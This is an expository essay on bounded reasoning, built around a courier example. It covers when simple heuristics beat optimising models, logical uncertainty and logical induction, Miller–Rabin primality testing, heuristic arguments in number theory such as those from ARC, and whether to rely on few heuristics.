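With enough data, the optimising models would outperform an equal split across assets. Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors usually work with five or ten years of data. The models have a better chance when there are few assets, or when the best portfolio is much better than an equally weighted one.

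Kirby and Ostdiek objected in 2011 that the test put the basic optimising model at a disadvantage by setting its target return much higher than that of equal division, which magnified its errors. With the same target return, the model could beat equal division on most of the data sets. But such improvements may not carry over to other assets. Li tested 13 rules meant to beat equal division, using 6,000 samples of US shares, and none did significantly better in more than 10% of the samples. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original study with data up to 2023. More of the models beat equal division in particular cases than in the original study, but still none did so on every data set and measure.

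DeMiguel and colleagues say they use equal division only as a benchmark and don't recommend it. That seems right. Their results are a good reason to distrust an optimiser with ten years of data on 50 assets, but they don't show that equal division is the best possible method.

### Using everything, but trusting it less

In the Mill Lane example, the courier could also mix the two averages. If the Mill Lane average gets a weight of w and the town average the rest, the expected squared error apart from noise is

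$$5(1-w)^2+9w^2$$

This is 9 for the full model (w = 1) and 5 for the simple rule (w = 0). It is lowest, at 3.2, when w = 5/14, or about 36%. The best prediction therefore gives the four visits to Mill Lane some weight, but less than the full model does.

Parpart and colleagues make the same objection to take-the-best and tallying. They show that both are extreme cases of Bayesian models, which combine the data with a prior, the assumptions made before any data are collected. Their first model assumes that the direction of each cue is known and that its weight is probably close to zero. As this prior gets stronger, the data matter less and the weights shrink towards the same tiny value. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect a comparison, so in the limit the model treats all cues equally, as tallying does. With a very weak prior, the model is nearly the same as regression. In their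 second model, the prior suppresses information about how the cues overlap, and the model can become take-the-best when the prior is infinitely strong.

They then tried priors of many strengths on the same 20 data sets. On each data set, some intermediate strength did best, regardless of how many training cases the models had. They conclude that "it is never optimal to discard information", provided the reasoner combines it with the right prior. This contradicts Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that, where a simple rule wins, people would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no effort.

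Regression also beat tallying in the tests of the first model, where both methods were given the direction of each cue in advance. So some of regression's errors in the original comparison probably came from getting the direction of a cue wrong.

A defender of heuristics can reply that the reasoner has to know how strong to make the prior. It is easier to show that some intermediate strength predicts best on each data set than to choose that strength beforehand. The Bayesian models in the investment study were designed to make this kind of correction, and they didn't consistently beat equal division either. Parpart and colleagues also concede that the intermediate models may take too much computation for a brain, in which case people might use heuristics to approximate them with less.

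The reply about computing doesn't apply to a courier with a phone, which could easily run such a model with ten cues. The reply about choosing the prior is stronger, but the choice doesn't always have to be precise. In the Mill Lane example, any weight below 71% on the street's own average beats the simple rule. But if Mill Lane were no different from the rest of the town, the weight would have to be below 20%. A courier who has no idea how much streets differ could reasonably keep using the town average until there are more records.

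### Knowing which environment one is in

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of its environment. They have found that tallying tends to do well when the cues overlap, when even the best weights predict only moderately well, and when there are at most ten cases per cue. Take-the-best suits environments where each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. If the true weights are 4, 2 and 1, for example, the later cues can never outweigh the first, so ignoring them doesn't change the prediction.

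But a good fit of this kind doesn't guarantee good predictions. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a more laborious version that recalculates the validity of the remaining cues after choosing each one. In an artificial environment where the cues were unrelated and each outweighed all the later ones, take-the-best had no bias but still predicted worse than the laborious version. It predicted better in another environment, where the cues were closely related to what they predicted. The difference in both environments was almost entirely due to variance, which also depends on the number of cases.

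So the courier needs evidence about the environment, which is hardest to get when simple rules are most useful. With only 20 records, a full model has high variance, but the courier also can't tell which method predicts better. By Hoeffding's inequality, the courier would need thousands of independent test cases to distinguish a success rate of 71% from one of 68%. With that many records to learn from, the full model might well predict as accurately as the simple rule. The courier therefore has to rely partly on results from similar problems, or on visible features of this one, such as having ten cues and only 20 records.

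### Finding a good toolbox

People face many kinds of problems, so they need more than one heuristic. Gigerenzer and his colleagues propose that the mind has an "adaptive toolbox", a set of heuristics and a way of choosing among them, and that evolution and learning have fitted this toolbox to the environment. Critics have asked whether evolution or learning could find a good toolbox in a reasonable time.

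Using a heuristic can be much easier than finding it. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a rule for heart-attack patients that asks at most three questions. The rule classifies a patient as high risk if their systolic blood pressure falls to 91 or below. Otherwise, it classifies a patient aged 62.5 or younger as low risk, and an older one as high risk only if their heart is beating abnormally fast. A doctor can apply the rule in moments, and it was more accurate than some complex statistical methods. But Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that constructing such a rule can take a lot of computing.

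Maria Otworowska, Iris van Rooij and colleagues proved that constructing a whole toolbox of heuristics can be intractable, and Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) extended the result in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*. They describe an environment as a list of situations, each with certain events present or absent and certain actions that would be satisfactory. Each heuristic is a short list of questions like the doctor's, and another such list determines which heuristic to use. A toolbox's score is the proportion of situations in which it produces a satisfactory action. With just 20 events and 10 actions, there are about 5 × 10⁵⁷ possible toolboxes.

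Rich and colleagues proved that finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches a required score is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can always do it. A large number of possible toolboxes wouldn't by itself make the search this hard. The problem is NP-hard for any fixed score above zero, even when a good enough toolbox is guaranteed to exist. If a toolbox already fits its environment and a single event, situation or action changes, finding a new toolbox that fits is still NP-hard, because a small change in the environment may require rebuilding the whole toolbox.

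These results concern the worst case, and some environments are easy. If there are two possible actions and one of them is satisfactory in each situation, always taking the one that is satisfactory more often succeeds at least 50% of the time. Rich and colleagues accept that the hard cases may be unusual, but they think defenders of the toolbox should then say which features of real environments make the search easy. Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, found restrictions on the environment under which a toolbox can be fitted efficiently, though real environments may not meet them.

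The results are less of a problem for a single heuristic. Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved that finding the best order of cues for take-the-best is intractable, and so is finding one close enough to the best. But take-the-best uses the order of validity instead, which is quick to compute. With 22 houses and ten cues, this takes 2,310 checks, one for each cue on each of the 231 pairs of houses. The order that best fits the known cases may also predict new ones less accurately than the validity order.

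They do weaken one common defence of intuition, that people's heuristics must be good because evolution or experience has shaped them. Rich and colleagues compare appealing to lucky adaptation with explaining 100 tails in a row by saying that a fair coin happened to land that way. The courier with twenty years on the same streets may still have excellent instincts, but the evidence for this is how the rounds have gone, not a general presumption that instincts fit their surroundings.

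### Accuracy and effort as separate reasons

A courier who uses the nearest-place rule to save time should switch to an exact solver if a new phone can run it instantly. The courier uses the town average for Mill Lane for a different reason, which is that a few visits are too little data for a reliable average of the street's own. A faster phone doesn't change that, but more visits to Mill Lane would be a reason to switch to the street's average, even on the old phone.

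To defend a simple rule as the better predictor, the courier needs some evidence that it beats the available alternatives on similar problems with about as many records. Those alternatives should include methods that use all the records but give the unreliable ones less weight. If the rule beats ordinary regression, the courier has good evidence for choosing it over regression, but still has to compare it with a well-chosen mixture if the phone can run one.

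## Evidence for mathematical claims that have not been proved

A courier wants to know whether the program Concorde, running on a phone, will find the shortest route through today's 60 places within ten seconds. The program, the phone and the distances already determine the answer, and someone with enough patience could work it out by hand. But in practice the only sure way to find out is to run the program and wait, which the courier hoped to avoid.

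The courier faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic and mathematics already settle but that the reasoner hasn't worked out. Much of what a reasoner would like to know about a method is uncertain in this way. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the courier to say that Concorde has a 95% chance of finishing in time, although that would be a natural thing to say.

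### Why every theorem gets probability 1

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. The output might depend on a coin toss we didn't see, which we can't work out by thinking. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which we could work out but haven't.

Probability theory works well for uncertainty about a coin toss, but not for uncertainty about a digit that someone could calculate but hasn't. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. That follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7. If it isn't a 7, the same reasoning gives the claim a probability of 0. In both cases the theory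 rules out 10%, the sensible answer for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2012) took up Savage's puzzle about betting on a remote digit of π. He proposed that the laws of probability should depend on what a person knows. You have to give a logical truth probability 1 only once you know it is a logical truth, and you have to consider B at least as probable as A only once you know that A implies B. Until you have computed the digit, all ten values are possible as far as you know, and you may give each a probability of 10%.

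This fits the usual argument for the laws of probability, which is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a courier pays 60p for a bet that returns £1 if Concorde finishes in time, and another 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't. The courier will lose 20p either way, and could have worked that out before betting. Now suppose someone pays 10p for a bet that returns £1 if the digit is a 7, and the digit is a 4. In a sense this bet was also bound to lose, but only a person who had computed the digit could have known. Losing to that person is no more irrational than losing to a bookmaker who has already seen how the coin landed.

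I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. He allowed probabilities to change through thought alone, and later called them "dynamic" probabilities. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss for White. A player may still reasonably give White a 70% chance of having a forced win, then raise it to 90% after analysing the same position for ten minutes.

Both proposals explain how the courier can be uncertain about Concorde, but they also permit arbitrary probabilities. Someone who is 99% sure, for no reason, that the digit is a 7 breaks none of Hacking's rules, provided the other nine digits share the remaining 1%. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to the general approach of relaxing the laws of probability until a proof is found, because that approach leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

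### Twenty rounds of a primality test

In some cases a theorem supplies the number. Suppose the courier's phone needs a 300-digit prime to encrypt customers' addresses. Trying every possible divisor would take far longer than the age of the universe. The phone can use the Miller–Rabin test instead, which Gary Miller devised in the 1970s and Michael Rabin turned into a randomised method. One round of the test on an odd number n goes like this:

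1. Write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd.
2. Pick a random whole number a from 1 to n − 1.
3. Find the remainder when n divides aᵈ. Square it and take the remainder again, until there are s remainders in all.
4. If the first remainder is 1, or any of them is n − 1, then n passes. Otherwise n is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors.

A prime always passes the test. If n is prime, raising a to the power n − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 (Fermat's little theorem), and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. The sequence of remainders produced by repeated squaring must therefore either start at 1 or include n − 1 before the final 1. A number that fails is certainly composite, even though the test hasn't found a factor.

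The Miller–Rabin primality test can be illustrated with the composite number 221 = 13 × 17. Since 220 = 2² × 55, the test uses the remainders of a^55 and a^110 on division by 221. The number passes if the first remainder is 1 or either remainder is 220. With a = 137, the remainders are 188 and 205, so 221 fails. With a = 174, they are 47 and 220, so it passes. It passes for only six of the 220 possible values of a.

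Rabin proved that an odd composite number passes the test for at most a quarter of the possible choices of a. The chance that it passes 20 independent rounds is at most (1/4)²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. This proved bound holds for every odd composite number, including one chosen to fool the test, because the only randomness is in the phone's choice of a. A track record of tests on sample numbers couldn't give the courier this guarantee.

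The theorem limits how often composite numbers pass all 20 rounds. The share of passing numbers that are composite also depends on how many composite numbers the phone tests for each prime. So when a 300-digit number passes, the theorem doesn't prove that it is prime or that it has a 9 × 10⁻¹³ chance of being composite, though the second is an easy mistake to make.

Near a large number N, about one in every ln N whole numbers is prime. For 300-digit numbers that is one in 691, or one in 345 if the phone tests only odd numbers. So it tests about 344 composites for every prime. The table compares this with an imaginary batch in which only one number in 10¹⁵ is prime.

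| Rounds | Greatest chance that a composite passes | Composites passing per prime, random odd 300-digit numbers | Composites passing per prime, if one in 10¹⁵ is prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | up to 86 | up to 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 0.00098 | up to 0.34 | up to 9.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | up to 0.00033 | up to 9.5 × 10⁸ |
| 20 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | up to 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | up to 909 |

If a random odd number passes 20 rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about one in three billion, which should be low enough for any courier. The true chance is much smaller, because most composites fail far more often than the theorem guarantees. But a number from the imaginary batch might still be overwhelmingly likely to be composite after passing 20 rounds. If a stranger supplies the number, the courier has to judge how likely the stranger was to supply a prime, and no theorem about the test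 can settle that.

Miller's original version tries every a up to a certain limit instead of choosing at random. Its verdict is always right if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, is true. With a later improvement to the limit, a 300-digit number needs about 950,000 rounds. The phone can therefore use this test, which is certain only if the conjecture holds, or the random test, which is much faster and has a proved and negligible error rate. The random test seems better grounded. Other methods can prove that a number is prime, but they are slower than 20 rounds and the courier would gain very little from them.

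### A market in unproved statements

Usually no theorem gives an error rate. Garrabrant and colleagues asked what would make probabilities reasonable for mathematical statements in general, before anyone has proved or refuted them, and in their answer they treated probabilities as prices.

Suppose there is a share in each statement φ, worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, written ℙₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. A slow but reliable process publishes a growing list of theorems. The list on day n, called Dₙ, might contain every statement with a proof of at most n characters. Traders see the prices and decide what to buy and sell. Each trader is an efficient program, meaning that its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

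Let Tᵢ be everything the trader buys and sells on day i, including the money that changes hands. Let W be any way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far, and let W(Tᵢ) be what the trade is worth if W is right. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ W\text{ consistent with }D_n\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader never risks more than some fixed sum, but its possible winnings grow forever. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

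If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day, risking a few dollars until the proof appeared and then making 50 cents a day without limit. Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose φ costs 20 cents, ψ costs 30 cents, and the list of theorems contains "φ or ψ". Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves φ or ψ separately. If no efficient trader can exploit the prices, such opportunities must disappear in the long run.

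The traditional betting argument rules out any probabilities that allow a sure loss, even one that only someone with unlimited computing power could arrange. Garrabrant and colleagues count only losses that an efficient program could arrange. Like Hacking, they limit what the opponent in the bet may know. But they can also fault the person who is sure of a 7 for no reason, because someone who keeps making such claims about remote digits will keep losing to a trader with a very simple strategy.

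"Logical Induction" proves that a computer can calculate prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Its algorithm lists the efficient traders and combines them into one firm, giving each a budget and giving less weight to those later in the list. Each day it looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the rules forbid traders from changing their orders abruptly when a price changes slightly. Consider the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and worth buying; otherwise it is false and worth selling. If traders could switch suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Because they have to switch gradually, there is some price at which they do neither.

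### Trusting a pattern before the proofs arrive

The most relevant result for a bounded reasoner is about patterns. Suppose φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are all theorems, and an efficient program can write them down, although proving them may take extremely long. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\to 1\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

The price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs take. If that price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again. It would never have more than $1 at stake and would make at least 10 cents each time, so it would exploit the market.

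Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all its inputs at once. Running the program proves the claim for any single input, but each run takes much longer than the last. After enough inputs, a logical inductor assigns probabilities that reflect the pattern long before each new run finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

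If there is no efficient way to predict very remote digits of π, the probability a logical inductor assigns to "this digit is a 7" approaches 10% for later and later digits. A logical inductor also learns to assign a high probability to the claim that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms. The axioms can't prove that no proof of any length derives a contradiction, and the probability assigned to that claim settles below 100%.

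All of these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate how long each theorem's price takes to come within a given distance of $1. If a program could, we could wait that long and check the price. A price that was still too low would show that the statement had no proof, and the price of a statement with no proof never settles at $1. We could then decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do.

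The criterion also doesn't limit how bad the prices can be on any given day. Traders can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days, so one could replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. A courier who has to leave in a few seconds therefore can't rely on this guarantee.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors aren't meant for practical use, and they describe the running time as "abysmal". The algorithm also can't focus on the particular statement somebody cares about. A courier couldn't restrict it to questions about Concorde, so metareasoning is still needed.

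They also point out that such probabilities are hard to judge by their record. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the statements in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether an unpredictable digit is even. The right probability for each new block is 50%. But after a true block of a billion statements, a reasoner who gave each one 50% looks badly underconfident. The statements aren't independent, because they all depend on the same digit, so a billion of them provide about as much evidence as one.

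I think the theory is best read as a defence of the general habit of trusting patterns without proof. The habit is reasonable because a reasoner who refused forever to trust an unproved pattern would lose to a simple strategy. The theory doesn't establish whether 50 successful checks are enough to trust this pattern today.

### Assuming independence until there is a reason not to

Mathematicians often have more to go on than a pattern. They have an argument with a gap in it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study a very common way of filling such gaps. If you can estimate the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, treat them as independent:

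$$P(A\text{ and }B)\approx P(A)\,P(B)$$

You then revise the estimate if you notice a connection.

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, and so is the number two places later. If we presume independence, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a billion gives an estimate of about 2.59 million pairs. The estimate grows without bound as the limit rises, so there should be infinitely many.

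But we do know some connections between x and x + 2. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 works the other way. If the two numbers were independent, neither would be divisible by 3 in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases. In fact this happens only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which is 1/3 of cases, so we multiply by 3/4. The corrections for 5, 7 and the later primes are smaller:

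$$2\times\frac34\times\frac{15}{16}\times\frac{35}{36}\times\cdots\approx 1.32$$

The corrected estimate is about 3,425,300 pairs. The actual number below a billion is 3,424,506, so the estimate is off by about 0.02%.

The same method can fail completely. Applied to x and x + 1, the first step again predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two ways an estimate can be wrong. By chance, there may be a few more or fewer pairs than expected, which the calculated probabilities allow for, or there may be a connection that nobody has noticed, which the probabilities leave out. The method gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, but nobody should be that confident.

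A heuristic argument can overlook a connection between numbers that is hard to see. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a heuristic argument that Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave in 1971 for Fermat's last theorem, the theorem that aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ has no solution in positive whole numbers when k is more than 2. A simple argument of this type starts with the roughly N³ ways to choose a, b and c up to N. For these choices, aᵏ + bᵏ − cᵏ is typically about as large as Nᵏ. If it is no more likely to be zero than any other number of that size, we should expect about N³⁻ᵏ solutions of size N. For k = 5 this shrinks quickly as N grows, so solutions should be rare or absent, and mathematicians proved in the 1820s that there are none. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem for every k in the 1990s. For k = 3, the estimate stays at about 1 however large N gets, which suggests infinitely many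 solutions, but mathematicians have known since the 18th century that there are none.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think the method has a good record. They sampled from a list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for over 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged their own arguments without fixed rules. Agreement with a conjecture is also weaker evidence for the method than agreement with a later proof.

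"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" proposes a way to give heuristic arguments formal rules. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. A "heuristic estimator" would take a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and return a best guess. The paper lists six properties that such an estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, it should accept ordinary proofs, and it should ignore repeated or irrelevant arguments. The paper reports no known estimator with all six.

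A simple estimator that returns the midpoint between the proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nothing else has been proved about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so they add up to 1. But the estimator gives each product ½, for a total of 2. Presuming that A and B are independent gives each product ¼, for the correct total of 1.

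Even a good estimator would sometimes get worse after hearing a valid argument. With twin primes, for example, someone who has noticed only that x + 2 is odd multiplies the first estimate by 2. The right factor is 1.32, so the corrected estimate is further off than the original. A reasoner who has time to look for only one connection therefore can't assume that finding it will help.

### Estimating an average without sampling

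Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems safe. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the center's recent work, describes an attempt to use such arguments to do at least as well as sampling.

One of its examples is estimating the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. A sampler might score 100 random numbers, get a total of 10, and estimate the average at 0.1. The alternative is to presume that each score is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that the scores are unrelated. The 100 known scores then provide no evidence about the rest, so the estimate is 10/2³⁰, which is almost exactly zero.

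If the scores behave like unrelated coin flips, their true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, while the average of 100 samples is typically off by about 0.1. Sampling would need about a billion scores to be as accurate as guessing zero. Mathematicians have proved that the scores balance in the long run, but not that they are unrelated in the way assumed here. The Alignment Research Center accepts that an estimator of this kind could perform terribly if one of its assumptions is false.

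The centre's most advanced result is about multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks that calculate each layer of numbers from weighted sums of the previous layer. The task is to estimate a network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Instead of running the network on many random inputs, as sampling does, the centre's algorithm uses the weights. It calculates the average, spread and other statistics of the numbers in one layer, uses these to estimate the same statistics for the next layer, and continues to the output. It needs less computation than sampling to reach the same average accuracy across networks with random weights.

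The centre conjectures that something similar is possible for every type of network and every level of accuracy, and calls this the Matching Sampling Principle. But the result for multilayer perceptrons is an average over random weights. A trained network's weights aren't random, and training may create the sort of connection that the presumption of independence misses. The centre hopes to find such structure during training and give it to the estimator as advice, but admits it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example. For a particular trained network, sampling is still the safer way to estimate an ordinary average.

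### A pattern that breaks near 10³¹⁶

The scores for prime factors also show how a long run of checks can mislead. In 1919 George Pólya noticed that the running total of the scores never seemed to rise above zero after the first number. The first exception is 906,150,257.

An even longer run concerns π(x), which here means the number of primes up to x. Since a number near t is prime with probability about 1/ln t, we can estimate π(x) by adding up those probabilities:

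$$\operatorname{li}(x)=\int_0^x\frac{dt}{\ln t}$$

The logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates π(x), the number of primes up to x. There are 50,847,534 primes up to a billion, and the estimate is 1,701 too high. It is too high at every x checked from 2 onwards, including all x up to 10¹⁹. Yet in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x) overtakes li(x) and falls behind again infinitely many times. In 1933 Stanley Skewes assumed the Riemann hypothesis and gave the first upper limit on where this starts, a number too long to write out. Mathematicians now know that π(x) is ahead somewhere near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. This is probably the first time, but they haven't proved it.

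The numbers up to 10¹⁹ are the smallest ones, not a random sample, and the pattern depends on size. A reasoner who treated 10¹⁹ successes as independent draws would conclude that failures occur less than once in about 3 × 10¹⁸ cases. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated, assuming some standard conjectures, that π(x) exceeds li(x) for about 0.000026% of values of x, if each doubling of x counts equally. That is about a trillion times the reasoner's upper limit.

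Knowing why the pattern holds would have helped more than further checking. A more careful version of the estimate subtracts about half of li(√x) to account for the squares of primes. At a billion, this predicts an excess of about 1,716, close to the actual 1,701. But the same theory includes other terms that rise and fall as x grows, and these occasionally combine to outweigh the correction. Someone who knows this has good reason both to expect li(x) to be too high at the next value checked and to doubt that it always is.

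The argument about x and x + 1, by contrast, was wrong, and checking a few pairs would have exposed the error at once. A bounded reasoner should therefore use both arguments and numerical checks where it can, and claim no more than it needs. A program that handles only numbers below 10¹⁹ can safely treat li(x) as an upper limit on the number of primes up to x (for x of at least 2), regardless of what happens near 10³¹⁶.

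## The argument for relying on as few heuristics as possible

A courier may have good evidence for each heuristic in a plan, such as the town average for stop times, the nearest-place rule for the route and a guess about the traffic. But a failure in any of them could spoil the round, so the courier may still worry about how many there are. Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer the simpler of two explanations. A similar principle for methods would be that a reasoner who can't prove its heuristics are good should rely on as few as possible.

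### Six premises and two conclusions

The argument below is a reconstruction, put together from points that statisticians, computer scientists and psychologists have made separately.

1. A heuristic doesn't guarantee the best answer, so anyone who relies on one assumes that it works well enough in the case at hand.
2. A bounded reasoner usually can't prove this assumption, and it may be false.
3. The more unproved assumptions a plan needs, the less likely it is that they are all true.
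4. The more heuristics a reasoner chooses among, the more likely it is that one of them has a good record by luck.
5. An exact procedure needs no assumption about the quality of its answer.
6. Other things being equal, a reasoner should prefer methods that need fewer unproved assumptions and are less likely to owe their record to luck.

People could draw two different conclusions from this:

- **A small toolbox.** The reasoner should use few distinct heuristics.
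- **Heuristics as a last resort.** The reasoner should use a heuristic only where it can't afford an exact procedure.

Having few heuristics is different from using them only as a last resort, and a courier can do either without the other. A courier who uses the nearest-place rule on every round has only one heuristic. But a round of six stops has only 360 possible routes, and a phone could check them all in an instant, so the courier isn't using the rule as a last resort. Another courier might use heuristics only when there is no time to solve the round exactly, but keep a dozen specialised ones for those mornings.

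### Ten steps that must all work

Suppose the courier finishes on time only if ten heuristic estimates (of parking, traffic, stop times and so on) are all good enough. If each is good enough with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

With 20 estimates it falls to 0.36. If the courier can replace five of the original ten with exact calculations, it rises to 0.77. This is a good reason to avoid heuristics where an exact method takes little computation.

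The figure of 0.60 depends on the estimates failing independently. The plan works 95% of the time if the estimates always fail on the same mornings, but only 50% of the time if no two ever fail on the same morning. A courier who knows how reliable each estimate is, but not how their failures are related, can conclude only that the plan's success rate lies between 50% and 95%.

The calculation gives weaker support for keeping a small set of heuristics, because it depends on the number of steps rather than the number of distinct heuristics. A heuristic used ten times still has ten chances to fail. Reusing one helps if the main doubt is whether it suits this town at all, since the courier then makes one doubtful assumption instead of ten.

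### Luck in a large field

Suppose the courier tries 1,000 new route-planning apps on ten past rounds, and each app has an even chance of beating the current one on any round. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one app wins all ten rounds is 62%. That app would look excellent, although it is no better than the current one.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one method's record is badly off. With m methods, the chance that at least one record is badly off is at most m times as large. If the courier accepts a total risk of δ, this gives a margin of

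$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for n independent test cases. The table uses 1,000 cases and a risk of 5%.

| What the courier chooses among | Number of methods | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One method, fixed in advance | 1 | 0.043 |
| A thousand methods | 1,000 | 0.073 |
| Ways of assigning ten heuristics to five kinds of round | 10⁵ | 0.087 |
| Ways of assigning two heuristics to twenty kinds of round | about 10⁶ | 0.094 |
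| Ways of assigning ten heuristics to twenty kinds of round | 10²⁰ | 0.16 |

The last margin is large enough to make a rule that works 70% of the time appear to work 86% of the time. But the margin grows slowly with m, because it depends on the logarithm of m. About 13,500 cases would bring it back down to 0.043.

Dividing the rounds into more kinds can also do more harm than adding heuristics. A courier with two heuristics and twenty kinds of round has a wider margin of error than one with ten heuristics and five kinds.

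Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, studied this problem for computer programs. Their reasoner uses N sample problems to choose a portfolio of κ settings for an algorithm, and a selector that picks one of those settings for each new problem. Performance ranges from 0 to H, and on any one problem it takes at most t different levels as the setting varies from low to high. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the gap between average performance on the samples and true average performance is then at most

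$$H\sqrt{\frac{\bar d+\kappa\log t}{N}}$$

where d̄ measures how flexibly the selector can sort problems into groups. They also proved that the gap can be nearly this large in the worst case, even with a very simple selector. In their example, every available selector sorts the problems into the same κ groups. But in each group the reasoner can choose a setting that just solves a particular sample problem or one that just misses it. Some choice of settings therefore matches any pattern of successes and failures on those κ problems.

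They then tested portfolios of settings for CPLEX, a widely used commercial solver, on the problem of choosing the winning bids in simulated auctions where people bid on bundles of goods. The selector used 140 features of each auction to predict which setting would need the smallest search. After training on 200,000 auctions, its results on new auctions kept improving as the portfolio grew to ten settings, although its results on the training auctions improved faster. After training on 1,000 auctions or fewer, with portfolios of up to 20 settings, adding settings eventually made its results on new auctions worse.

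So a large portfolio can be a mistake with few samples but a good idea with many. The experiment also shows that premise 4 applies to exact procedures as much as to heuristics. CPLEX is an exact solver under every setting, and the settings affect only how much it searches. A reasoner who chooses among many exact procedures by their past speed can overfit in the same way, so this danger is no reason to prefer exact procedures to heuristics.

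### Whether policies should be simple

Occam's razor is usually a principle about beliefs, and it isn't obvious that it applies to policies, meaning rules for what to do. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so making one hypothesis more probable makes others less so. Short descriptions are also scarce, since there are only four strings of two binary digits and eight of three. An efficient code gives the shortest descriptions to the most probable hypotheses, which is one way to link simplicity with probability.

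Usefulness has no fixed total that options must share, so if the courier finds out that one app is better than expected, the other apps are no worse. A policy's expected utility also depends only on the actions it leads to. A huge table that lists the right action for every situation therefore has the same expected utility as a simple rule that recommends the same actions, if we ignore the memory and computation needed to store and use the table.

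Simple beliefs may still lead to simple policies. If a courier adopts a simple hypothesis about the traffic and then does whatever is best if it is true, the policy has a short description: the hypothesis plus "do what is best". But working out what the policy recommends may take far too much computing, and the courier may then need a heuristic to find a good action.

A reasoner may also prefer simple policies because it has to estimate how good each policy is. Picking the policy that scores best on noisy trials can lead to overfitting, just as fitting a curve can, and a bias towards simpler policies may reduce overfitting for the same reason that a bias towards simpler curves does.

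Limited computation is another reason to rely on few heuristics. If a problem has only complicated solutions, a bounded reasoner may be unable to find them, so it loses little except search time by looking only for simple ones. If other people have to follow a rule or rely on it, a simple rule also leaves fewer unclear cases for them to argue about or exploit.

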